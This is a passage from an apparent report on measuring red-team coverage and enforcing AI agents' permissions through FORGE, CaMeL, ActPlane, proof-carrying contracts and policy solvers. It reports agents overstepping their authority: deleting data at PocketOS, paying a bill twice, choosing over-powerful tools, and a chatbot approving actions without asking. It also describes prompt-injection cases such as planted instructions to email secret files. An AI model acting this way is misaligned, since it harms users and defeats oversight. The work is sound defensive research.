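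(40 × 0.909 − 27) / 13 ≈ 0.72

So it succeeded at least 72% of the time in scenarios that had each withstood 200 attempts. The two attackers had the same coverage when measured by the number of scenarios.

A tester can check the third premise directly by planting known weaknesses and seeing whether the red team finds them. If the team finds all ten planted weaknesses, its true detection rate is probably at least 74%, by the same binomial reasoning with 95% confidence. This estimate applies only to weaknesses as easy to find as the planted ones, and testers can plant only kinds of weakness that are already known.

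### Ways to measure coverage

The simplest measure of coverage counts threat categories, such as data leaks, destruction of files and unauthorized payments. It is easy to explain but almost too easy to satisfy. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) points out that one category contains many different outcomes. An agent may leak a password or a social security number, by email or in a public post, at its user's request or because of instructions on a website. The paper's method for generating tests therefore counts distinct outcomes and distinct sequences of tool calls. It produced about 2.5 times as many kinds of outcome as simpler methods and about twice as many sequences.

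Those comparisons between test suites don't measure what share of all possible sequences the tests covered. An agent with ten tools can make 111,110 different sequences of one to five calls, before counting variations in the arguments. Most wouldn't serve any sensible task, but a tester would have to decide which ones to leave out.

For authorization, counting permissions is more useful. The tester lists every action the agent's credentials allow and checks, for each one, whether any test gave the agent a reason to misuse it. This list is finite, and software can often generate it. At PocketOS, the list would have included deletion if it had come from the hosting provider's record of the token's permissions rather than from what the company believed the token could do. But testing a permission once gives little evidence of the circumstances in which the agent would misuse it.

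Engineers of conventional software handle circumstances with t-way testing. They list the conditions that might matter and choose tests so that every combination of values of any t conditions appears at least once. The method relies on the expectation that most faults need only a few conditions to coincide. With three conditions of two values each, there are eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair:

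| Test | Sender | Invoice | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | Routine | Can be reached |
| 2 | Known | Urgent | Cannot be reached |
| 3 | Unknown | Routine | Cannot be reached |
| 4 | Unknown | Urgent | Can be reached |

The reduction in tests grows quickly as the number of conditions increases. For ten conditions with two possible values each, six tests can cover every combination of values for any two conditions, and 12 can cover every combination for any three. Testing all combinations of the ten would take 1,024 tests.

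The four tests above never combine an unknown sender, an urgent invoice and a user who can't be reached, which may be the most dangerous situation. To include it, the tester would have to cover all sets of three conditions. The method also doesn't cover conditions that nobody listed, such as the length of the inbox in Summer Yue's case.

When an agent behaves randomly, one test of each combination is not enough. If the agent oversteps in 20% of runs when two conditions coincide, a single test will miss this 80% of the time. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it, so the six tests for ten conditions become 84. Even then, the conditions describe the situation only in broad terms, and the agent may respond differently if the same urgent invoice is worded another way.

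### Estimating undiscovered failure types

None of these measures indicates how much is missing from the tester's own list. Good–Turing estimation, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, attempts this using the failures found so far. If many types of failure have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. With N observed failures, of which f₁ belong to types seen exactly once, the estimated probability that the next failure will be of a new type is

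f₁ / N

Let pᵢ be the probability that a failure is of type i. The average probability that the next failure will be of an unseen type is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ over all types. The average value of f₁/N is almost the same, the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. The tester can therefore use f₁/N to estimate the probability of an unseen type without knowing any of the pᵢ or how many types exist.

Suppose a red team makes 2,000 attempts against the invoice assistant and succeeds 40 times. It sorts the successes into ten types, which occur 14, 9, 6, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Four types occur only once, so the chance that the next success will be of a new type is about 4/40, or 10%. With so few successes the estimate is rough, and the true chance could easily be 20%. The chance that the next attempt will produce a new type is about 4/2,000, so the team can expect about one new type in the next 500 attempts.

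A related formula, called Chao1, estimates the minimum number of undiscovered types. It squares the number of types seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. Here that gives 4² / (2 × 2) = 4, so at least about four types probably remain undiscovered.

These estimates assume that the successes are independent draws from a fixed mix of types. Red teamers violate this assumption in ways that can bias the estimates down or up. Someone who has found an attack that works tends to reuse it, as the person who wrote the 63 similar attacks did, which makes the search look more complete than it is. If one person had produced all 14 successes of the most common type by resending one email, it would be more reasonable to count them once. That would leave 27 successes with five types seen once, and the estimate would rise from 10% to 19%. A team that earns a bonus for novelty will avoid repeating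 itself, which biases the estimate upwards.

The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a type. If every difference in wording makes a new type, all 40 successful attacks are unique and the estimate is 100%. If the only types are "leak" and "payment", both have probably appeared many times, which makes the estimate zero. The tester should choose the definition before looking at the results. A useful definition would group attacks that the same repair would stop.

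Even under ideal conditions, the estimate applies only to the mix of attacks this team produces. Attackers with other skills may favour types the team would almost never try, and an undiscovered type may be the most harmful. The method is least useful when a red team finds nothing. With no failures, f₁/N is zero divided by zero, and dividing by attempts instead gives an estimate of zero with no indication of its uncertainty. The rule of three is better in this case. After 2,000 clean and independent attempts, it gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.15% on the chance that the next attempt of the same kind succeeds.

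### Auditing a benchmark's coverage with SafeAudit

A tester can generate new cases and check whether an existing benchmark would have prepared an agent for them, instead of estimating what the benchmark is missing. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeAudit, a tool that does this. It mostly generates tasks that well-meaning or unclear users might give, not attacks, but the question of coverage is the same.

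SafeAudit first prompts a language model with a list of the agent's tools to generate realistic workflows, which are sequences of tool calls that a user's request might trigger. The model also identifies where each workflow could go wrong, such as the agent silently picking between two matching contacts, using an outdated account number, or failing to check that an action took effect. SafeAudit then turns each workflow into concrete cases with different users, some of whom are in a hurry or have told the agent not to ask questions. The main experiment used 500 cases for each environment, in 25 groups of 20.

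It then converts the benchmark into safety rules:

1. For each case in the benchmark, a language model writes a specific rule, saying what the agent must or must not do, that prevents the unsafe behaviour in that case.
2. An algorithm selects a small set of rules that together deal with the benchmark's cases, and a person removes duplicates.
3. SafeAudit adds the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. After each addition it reruns the new cases that are still unsafe, and drops those that a judge model now considers safe.
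4. The cases that remain unsafe under all the rules count as uncovered. The uncovered rate is their share of all the generated cases.

In one case, a user told an agent to answer an invoice using only the information in the same email. The agent replied to the right email but took the payment link from a different, forwarded email that may have been malicious. No rule from the benchmark prevented this.

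Chen and colleagues tested three benchmarks in four environments each and report that the benchmarks did not cover more than 20% of unsafe patterns. The uncovered rate averaged 31% over all 12 environments and the three small models in the main experiment, with individual rates from 5.6% to 78.0%. With GPT-5, a stronger model, the rates were 6.6% to 13.4% in the five environments tested. In the email environment, the rate was 56.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 9.8% for GPT-5. Both models were tested with the same benchmark, so the uncovered rate partly measures how well a model applies the rules to new situations.

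Dropping a case after one safe run probably makes the rate too low when an agent behaves randomly. A case that is unsafe in 80% of runs would have only an 11% chance of remaining after ten rounds, even if the rules had no effect. Errors by the judge can raise or lower the rate. With a different judge for GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8% in the email environment and rose from 37.8% to 43.6% in a banking environment.

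The uncovered rate measures coverage only relative to the cases that the generator produces. Chen and colleagues tried two other generators with the same email environment, rules and agent. One, which asked a model directly for unsafe cases, gave an uncovered rate of 31.8%. The other, adapted from the method of Zhou and colleagues, gave 40.0%. With the original generator's result, that makes three different rates for one benchmark, and none of them measures the share of all possible failures that the benchmark misses. Chen and colleagues accept that the full space is unlimited and do not claim completeness.

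They also found that the uncovered rate rises as SafeAudit generates more cases and then levels off. The plateau could mean that few failures remain, but it could equally mean that the language model has started to generate similar cases. A developer can still use the uncovered cases as new tests, and a high rate is good evidence that a benchmark is too narrow. A rate of zero would show only that this generator could no longer produce a case that the rules failed to handle.

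## What does enforcement outside the model guarantee?

Random tests and red teams can try only some of the requests an agent might make. An enforcement point checks each request as it arrives, so no one has to predict what the agent will request. If the check applies the policy exactly and no request can bypass it, it guarantees that no forbidden request gets through, which testing a sample of requests cannot do.

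For example, the invoice assistant's payments are capped at €1,000 per recipient per day. Each recipient's total starts the day at zero, an allowed payment keeps it within the cap, and a blocked payment leaves it unchanged. So the total can never exceed the cap, whatever payments the assistant requests and in whatever order.

The same argument can be written as a probability:

P(rule broken) = Σᵣ P(r) × V(r)

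The probability that a run breaks the rule is the sum of P(r)V(r) over every possible run r. P(r) is the probability that the agent produces that run, and V(r) is 1 if the run breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. A statistical test estimates the sum by sampling runs. Enforcement makes V(r) zero for every run, so the sum is zero whatever the values of P(r). A higher temperature, a new model or a malicious email changes only P(r). Testing alone would take about three million runs without a violation to bound the rate at one in a million.

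Instructions in a prompt affect only P(r). *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that telling an agent not to email customer data makes it less likely to try, but does not stop it if it does. With enforcement, chance still affects whether the agent finishes its task, how often it is blocked, and what it does within the rules.

### Conditions for the guarantee

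The idea is much older than AI agents. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made checking every access, which they called complete mediation, one of their design principles for protecting information.

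Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, apply the idea to agents. Their guarantee depends on four conditions:

1. Every action that the policy covers passes the enforcement point before it takes effect.
2. The enforcement point has accurate facts about the action, the requester and the relevant history.
3. The agent can't alter the enforcement point, its records or its rules.
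4. The policy correctly expresses what the user wants.

The invoice assistant could fail any of them. If it can run code, it might write a script that contacts the bank directly, bypassing the check in the payment tool. The chance of a violation then depends again on the assistant's random behaviour, and is at least the chance that it overpays this way.

The second condition can fail when requests overlap. Suppose a supplier has received €300 today, and the assistant requests two payments of €400 at the same moment. If the enforcement point checks both before recording either, it will allow both, and the supplier will have received €1,100.

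The third condition fails if the assistant can edit the file that stores the totals. The fourth failed at PocketOS, where the token gave the agent far more authority than the company intended. Checking the policy for such errors is a separate task. All four conditions concern ordinary software and the rules people write for it, so engineers can examine them without predicting what the model will do.

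### Which rules can be enforced?

A fixed list of permissions can't express every rule. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. Each action may be harmless alone, but together they may leak data. A list that ignores earlier actions has to allow the combination or forbid one of the actions altogether. To block only the combination, the enforcement point has to track what the agent has already done in the run.

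In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it can enforce only safety properties, even with unlimited memory. A safety property is a rule whose violation always becomes visible at some finite point, after which nothing the agent does can undo it. The payment cap is a safety property, but a rule that something must eventually happen is not, because after any finite time it could still happen.

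In July 2026 Ray proved a related result for a gate that checks each action before it takes effect and can refuse one action without ending the run. He requires the gate to prevent every violation and never interfere with an agent whose actions comply. This is possible if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can compute, from the history and the available facts, whether the next action would break the rule.

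The gate enforces a rule of this kind by refusing exactly the actions that would break it. If the rule is not a safety property, some endless sequence of actions breaks it even though the agent could still have complied after any finite number of steps. The gate must therefore allow every step, and so it allows the whole violation.

Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the money has already gone. If the gate refuses, it blocks an assistant that would have paid and then confirmed. A more powerful mechanism, called an edit automaton, could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both, but only if the payment can wait.

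A company could instead forbid any new payment until the assistant has confirmed the previous one. This rule is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it. A 24-hour deadline for confirmation would also make violations visible at a definite time, but a gate that can only refuse actions couldn't make the assistant confirm the payment.

All three rules of the invoice assistant are safety properties. A gate can enforce the payment cap and the revocation rule exactly, but it can enforce the personal-data rule exactly only if the judgment about what a message contains is always right. A classifier is sometimes wrong, so using one gives that rule only a statistical guarantee. The company could get an exact guarantee by blocking every message to an unapproved recipient, but this would also block harmless ones.

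### How FORGE checks an action against its history

Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, an enforcement system that makes decisions based on the history of a run. It treats the agent as a black box that may attempt anything, and works in five steps:

1. It records every event, meaning each message, tool call and tool result.
2. It links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. A model's reply is linked to every message in its context, because nobody can tell which ones it used.
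3. When the agent requests an action, it holds the request and gathers facts about the action, the authenticated identity behind it, and the events that led to it. It waits until the record of those events is complete.
4. It evaluates the policy. One rule that denies the action outweighs any that allow it, and if no rule applies, a default set by the operator does.
5. It releases the action, or blocks it and tells the agent why.

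The policies are in Datalog, a language in which each rule derives a new fact from known ones. For any finite set of facts, evaluation always finishes and gives a single answer. A policy against data theft can use this rule:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The rule denies action a if the action sends something to an outsider, untrusted input has influenced it, and it carries sensitive data. Two other pairs of rules define the last two conditions. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and secrecy spreads in the same way. The definitions are recursive, so they cover chains of influence of any length.

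In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address.

| Event | What happens | Tainted | Carries a secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | A system message configures the agent | No | No |
| v1 | The user asks for a summary | No | No |
| v2 | The agent asks to read the document | No | No |
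| v3 | The file system returns the document | Yes | No |
| v4 | The agent asks to read a secret file | Yes | No |
| v5 | The file system returns the secret file | Yes | Yes |
| v6 | The agent tries to email an outsider | Yes | Yes |

FORGE blocks the email at v6 without having to detect the planted instruction or determine why the agent tried to send the message. If the agent had read only the supplier's document, the same rule would have allowed the email.

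Once both files are in the agent's context, the rule blocks every later email to an outsider, even one that uses neither file. But it would let the agent email the secret file to an outsider on its own initiative, as long as the agent had read nothing untrusted. This gap matters because agents often overstep without an attacker. A rule that denied every external email carrying a secret would close the gap but block more legitimate work.

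### What happened when researchers tested FORGE

In a small test based on this example, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini had a written instruction not to leak data. Without FORGE, it sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, no data got out in five trials under any of three policy settings, and the agent still completed all the harmless tasks. On their own, five clean trials would leave room for a violation rate as high as 45%. The argument from FORGE's design is stronger evidence, and the trials only help to check that the argument's conditions held.

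The largest test used AgentDojo and GPT-4o, an older model, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, each repeated five times. Every row of the table includes a simple defence, in which the harness repeats the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results. The attack figures leave out attempts that FORGE blocked.

| Additional defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
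|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Only tools chosen for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with information-flow rules | 0.3% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 0.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The information-flow rules, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, forbid consequential actions once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. The invoice assistant could pay almost no invoices under these rules, because they all come from outside. For each action, the provenance rules check whether the user asked for its effect and whether details such as the recipient came from an acceptable source.

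About ten of 4,745 attacks still succeeded under the provenance rules because mediation was incomplete. These attacks concerned the agent's final written reply, which FORGE didn't check.

FORGE also enforced approvals in a system where several agents look up drug labels in a US Food and Drug Administration database. Agents made 40 unauthorized accesses in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. All 15 final answers were correct in both conditions.

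In simulated customer service, blocking actions helped agents succeed. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, because agents could use the reason for a block to correct their mistakes. The rules were translated from the benchmark's own written policies, so less accurate rules might not help. The effect varied by model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on airline tasks with FORGE (81.0%) than without it (82.5%).

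### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, changes how the agent works so that untrusted outside text can't choose its actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a privileged model that reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text. The quarantined model has no tools and can only return values such as a name or an address. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.

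Suppose the plan is to read some messages, find Bob's email address in them and send him the time of a meeting. A planted instruction to forward passwords has no effect, because the plan contains no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. But a different planted instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

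*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all prompt injection attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of utility comparatively modest.

Separating the models limits the influence of untrusted text, but the privileged model can still write a plan that exceeds the user's authority. Many of the violations in AuthorizationBench happened without an attacker, and in CaMeL only the policy checks would stop such violations.

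Having the plan in advance allows some checks that a gate can't make. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the plan into a finite model and use a program called a model checker to examine every path through it. They can require, for example, that every incident ticket the agent opens is eventually closed. If some path leaves a ticket open, the checker returns that path, and the privileged model can repair the plan before any tool runs. The method assumes that loops can repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

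### Enforcement in the operating system

A check on tool calls can miss what happens inside a tool. An agent forbidden to save code changes with Git can write a script that does so and then ask to run it. The check receives only the request to run a script. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) moves the check into the operating system's kernel, which handles every program start, file write and network connection.

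ActPlane attaches labels to programs, files and connections, and passes those labels along when one of them influences another. If a program reads a password file, it acquires that file's label, and a rule can then stop it from contacting the internet. Rules can also depend on the order of events. For example, a rule can forbid the agent from saving changes unless the tests have passed since the last edit.

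The evaluation of ActPlane used 38 rules from real software projects and 190 generated coding sessions, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three systems that checked tool calls detected between 34% and 40% overall, and almost none of the violations hidden in a separate file.

The kernel applies its rules deterministically, yet ActPlane missed nearly a quarter of the violations, mainly because a language model had translated the written rules too narrowly. After the model revised its translations once using the missed cases, detection rose to 94.7%. This was measured on the same sessions, so the result may not carry over to new ones.

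ActPlane has gaps too. A rule that matches Git by name won't catch a custom program that does the same job, although ActPlane can still control that program's file writes and connections. Some rules block an action before it happens, but others kill the program afterwards, which may be too late if the action can't be undone.

The best place for a check therefore depends on the rule. The operating system is well placed to detect a hidden script but not to apply the payment cap, because the connection to the bank is normally encrypted, so the kernel can't read the amount. The payment service is better placed to apply the cap because it receives the amount of every payment, whichever program sends it.

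### Requiring a proof for each action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that the agent prove each action acceptable. The user states what must remain true, and the agent attaches a mathematical proof to every tool call. A program called the Airlock works out what needs proving and runs the call only if the proof is valid. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, while the Airlock can check it easily.

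In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The contract limits spending to €2,000 including fees, allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. When a planted email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the agent can't construct a valid proof, because the statement it would have to prove is false.

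Ciliberto and colleagues contrast contracts with policies, whose authors must foresee every situation in which a permitted action could cause harm. A contract can set a total budget without limiting the size of each payment.

They prove that the contract's constraints hold at every moment, for any sequence of requests and proofs. The proof assumes that:

- the proof checker accepts only valid proofs,
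- the descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools can do,
- the Airlock's own actions keep to the contract,
- the Airlock runs as designed.

None of these assumptions concerns the agent. The one about tools may be the hardest to justify, because a valid proof won't protect the budget if a hotel can charge a cancellation fee that its description leaves out. Human judgment has no formula, so the two parties agree on a model and a prompt to rate the hotels and treat the model's answers as correct. The guarantee covers only the recorded rating, which may be high even if the hotel is bad.

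The Airlock can also act without the agent. It can end the contract at a deadline and return the client's deposit, which a gate that only refuses actions couldn't do.

### Replaying the same request under different permissions

Comparing an agent's violations under a broad and a narrow permission policy can be misleading if each policy is tested on new runs. The agent may happen to request a deletion under one policy and a harmless read under the other, and that difference would be weak evidence about enforcement.

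Hagverdiyev avoided this in the October 2026 experiment described in Section 1 by submitting each recorded request under four authorization conditions, resetting the service each time. The first condition used a token with no limits on actions or resources. The other three limited the agent to the actions and resources needed for the task. Of these, one used only a limited token, one also required proof that the sender held a secret key, and one had Open Policy Agent make the authorization decision.

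The five models attempted each of 128 attack scenarios ten times. The limited conditions stopped all 1,649 out-of-scope requests that took effect under the broad token. Since the request and starting state were the same, only the authorization could account for the difference. Under the broad token, harmful actions took effect after 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model. Under limited permissions, the rate was zero for all five. The models still behaved differently, but with enforcement those differences no longer affected whether harmful actions took effect.

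The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the researcher's list of permitted actions determined both which requests counted as out of scope and which ones the limited conditions allowed. The test could therefore reveal a fault in enforcement but not a mistake in the list. The check also covered only the action and the resource, and the scenarios had fixed attack goals, so many of the out-of-scope requests probably repeated the same test.

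The experiment doesn't show that the secret key or Open Policy Agent is useless. A key protects against stolen tokens, for example, which the main experiment didn't include. The zero result also doesn't cover misuse of a permission the agent needs. In an earlier pilot, an agent paid the same legitimate bill twice, and limited permissions allowed both payments. Preventing that requires a rule that checks earlier payments.

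A smaller test with six AgentDojo tasks gave a similar result. The benchmark counted a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs under broad permissions and in none of 24 under limited ones. But agents completed the user's task in only five of the runs with broad permissions and six of those with limited ones, so the test provides little evidence about useful work.

### The cost in blocked tasks and delay

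A gate that blocks everything would satisfy every safety property, so a guarantee is useful only if the agent can still work. With FORGE's provenance rules, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. In the paired-replay experiment, by contrast, the service refused none of the 2,463 permitted requests that followed a planted instruction, but the researcher had fitted those permissions to each task by hand.

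ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 sessions that followed the rules, almost always because a rule was too broad. When it blocked a real violation, agents that received the reason corrected their behaviour in 97.7% of cases, compared with 31.4% for agents that received only a generic refusal. However, with generic refusals, ActPlane wrongly interfered with only one of the rule-following sessions.

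The checks are fast. FORGE's median decision time was under a millisecond in the customer-service tests. Requests in Hagverdiyev's experiment took about 2 milliseconds with a broad or limited token and 14 to 24 with Open Policy Agent. ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% with 32 rules, and a demanding software build by less than 8.4% with 100 rules.

Most of the delay comes after a block, when the agent has to call the model again to find another way. The table gives FORGE's mean times per run.

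| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, provenance rules | 5.9 s | 7.7 s |
| AgentDojo, information-flow rules | 5.9 s | 10.2 s |
| Airline customer service | 67.1 s | 70.7 s |
| Retail customer service | 63.8 s | 63.6 s |
| Drug-label research | 59.4 s | 67.3 s |

### Has anyone proved that the enforcement works?

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems that let users set permissions for agents. Eleven have formally defined policies and 12 make deterministic decisions, but none has a proof that its enforcement is correct. FORGE is one of the 21. Its developers analysed the design formally, but nobody has verified the program that implements it.

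The guarantee for a running system therefore depends partly on testing and inspecting the enforcement code. This is much easier than testing the agent, because the code is small and its decisions are repeatable. Michael and Roesner argue that the code would be a good target for formal verification. Amazon's policy language Cedar, built for conventional access control, already has a verified procedure for evaluating policies. But even a perfect procedure can't stop an action that never reaches it, so a full proof would have to cover every route by which the agent can act.

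Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but sometimes approved an action without asking the user. In one case it created an email draft and explained that it had inferred permission from the request. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. When a model decides whether its own action needs approval, the outcome depends on the model's behaviour, so the guarantee no longer applies.

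## How can one check that the policy permits only what was intended?

Even perfect enforcement can't correct a policy that grants more than the user intended, as one did at PocketOS. Excess permission is common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more permission than they needed. The excess persists because its holders never use most of it. For example, a backup script with permission to delete files will never delete any if it contains no delete command.

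An agent doesn't run a fixed list of commands. Suppose it has a 1 in 100,000 chance per run of using a permission it doesn't need. At 10,000 runs a day, it will do so about 37 times a year. Some agents use excess power far more often. The same paper cites tests in 544 scenarios, where 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes instructing or training agents to use higher privileges only as a last resort, but the agents would still have the permissions they don't need.

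### Unit tests and mutation tests

Much of the checking needs no agent. Policy unit tests use the method described in Section 1, a list of requests with their correct decisions. For the invoice assistant's €1,000 payment cap, a tester might begin with four:

| Already paid today | Requested payment | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €400 | Allow |
| €700 | €300 | Allow |
| €700 | €400 | Deny |
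| €0 | €1,200 | Deny |

Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. A program makes small deliberate changes to the policy, and each altered copy is called a mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. According to *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023), a higher share of killed mutants usually means better test cases.

| Change to the payment rule | A test that fails |
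|---|---|
| The total must stay below €1,000, not at or below it | €300 after €700 |
| The rule ignores earlier payments | €400 after €700 |
| The rule refuses every payment | €400 after €0 |
| The cap rises to €1,050 | None |

The four tests kill three of the four mutants. A fifth test, a payment of €301 after €700, kills the last one, because the correct policy denies it and the mutant allows it.

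*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes larger changes of this kind. Its system decides which third-party tools an agent may use and which calls it may make with them. The full set of rules classified all 20 tool-call test scenarios correctly. Removing the rules about dangerous combinations of actions and about tools that don't behave as declared reduced accuracy substantially, so the scenarios do exercise those rules. But even if the scenarios had been a random sample, 20 correct answers would leave room for an error rate of 14%.

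In a separate test, the system had to decide which of 16 tools to admit, eight of which had hidden malicious behavior. Its best scores (88% accuracy and an F1 of 0.86) match what it would get by admitting two malicious tools and rejecting no harmless ones. Because the rules are deterministic, the same evidence would always lead to the same mistakes.

Mutation testing covers only the kinds of mistake that the mutants represent. Suppose a colleague adds a second rule to the payment policy, allowing any payment up to €50, so that small bills don't have to wait. All five tests involve larger payments, so they still pass.

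### Asking a solver for a counterexample

In Amazon's policy language Cedar, the policy with the extra rule looks like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.paidToday + context.amount <= 1000 };

permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount <= 50 };
```

Each rule looks reasonable by itself. To find out whether they break the cap together, the tester can use an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions or proves that none exist. Let s be the amount already paid to the recipient today and a the amount of the new payment. The query has three conditions:

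1. The request is possible: s ≥ 0 and a > 0.
2. The policy allows it: s + a ≤ 1000 or a ≤ 50.
3. It breaks the cap: s + a > 1000.

The third condition rules out the first half of the second condition, so a must be at most 50 and s + a must be more than 1000. The solver returns an example that satisfies all the conditions, such as s = 980 and a = 40, for a total of €1,020. Once a supplier has received €1,000, the assistant could keep paying it €50 at a time without limit.

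In Cedar, a rule that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. The tester can therefore repair the policy by adding a rule that forbids payments when s + a > 1000. The repeated query then requires s + a to be both at most 1000 and more than 1000, so the solver finds it unsatisfiable. This result covers every possible amount.

The proof about the rules does not cover the software that supplies s, the day's total. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, point out that Cedar is stateless, meaning it keeps no record of earlier requests. If the enforcement point never updates the total, the proof remains valid but the cap doesn't work.

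Solver checks are well established in cloud computing. Zelkova, which dates from 2018, uses a solver to analyse access policies on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. In July 2024 AWS added a check for whether a policy gives the public access to a resource. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announces an open-source toolkit for Cedar. Cedar's analysis can compare two policies and return a request that one allows and the other refuses, so a reviewer can see what an update changes.

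*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) uses a solver to check every policy update. The system describes each action by a fixed set of facts, such as whether its arguments came from an untrusted source. A language model proposes rules based on tool descriptions, harmless tasks and attacks that got through. For each safety assertion, the solver then looks for a possible combination of facts for which the policy's decision breaks the assertion. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. The developers deploy the policy only when the solver has proved that no such combination exists for any assertion and an administrator has confirmed the rules.

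On test cases from the benchmark used to develop each policy, attacks succeeded at most 0.7% of the time with any of four models. On unfamiliar tasks, however, the policies blocked nearly everything. On the AgentDyn benchmark, one agent completed 76.7% of ordinary tasks with no defence, 60.0% under a policy developed on AgentDyn, and 10.0% under a policy developed on another benchmark, AgentDojo. Assertions that only forbid things don't catch this problem, so a tester also needs queries that look for necessary requests the policy refuses.

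In ActGov, a language model also fills in some of the facts while the agent runs. If the model mistakes an attacker's account number for one the user gave, the verified policy will produce the wrong decision.

### Who checks the invariants?

A solver compares a policy with conditions written by a person or a model, which can also be wrong. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. AutoCedar splits written requirements into small formal statements, and a reviewer, either a person or a language model, approves them one at a time. From the approved statements, it calculates which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. A model then writes the policy, and a solver checks it against this target and returns a counterexample if the policy fails.

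The researchers tested the system on 200 cases for which they had a correct policy. It finished 197, and every finished policy passed the solver checks, but only 178 matched the correct one. In the other 19, the target that the solver checked against was wrong. In 17 of those, the target required access that the correct policy denies, so policies that granted too much passed the checks. The study didn't evaluate human reviewers, who might have caught some of these errors.

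Even the vocabulary of a policy can contain a mistake that no later check will find. In one example from the study, a musician shares an album with her band through an app. If the app records only that a user has the role "band member", a rule for band members will give access to members of every band, and the solver can't detect that the musician meant only her own. Vatsa and colleagues avoid this by recording which band made the album and who belongs to that band.

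### When no program can analyse the policy

For some policy languages, no program can correctly determine for every policy whether a rule can ever fire, meaning whether any sequence of actions would break it. Ray proved that this question is undecidable if the language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so someone writing a policy could include a rule that fires exactly when a given program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine whether programs stop.

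Ray also describes a more limited language in which the question always has a computable answer. In this language, counters can only go up, and a rule can compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter. Rules about individual recipients must refer to one recipient at a time and apply to all recipients in the same way.

These limits make the problem finite. The analysis can treat all totals above the €1,000 cap as one case, because their exact values don't matter. Since every recipient is subject to the same rule, examining one is enough. The analysis always finishes, though it may take a very long time for a complicated policy.

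The payment cap and the revocation rule fit this language. A rule that payments to new suppliers may never exceed payments to old ones doesn't fit, because it compares two counters. Someone might still be able to analyse that rule, but the general method no longer guarantees an answer. Cedar avoids this difficulty by evaluating each request separately, so the software around it has to keep the totals.

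### Policies written by a language model

Few users will write formal rules for every task, so developers increasingly have a language model write them. Since March 2026, AWS has offered companies a service that converts rules in ordinary language into Cedar (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Other systems generate a new policy from each user request. Enforcement remains deterministic, but the rules now come from a random process that is sensitive to wording.

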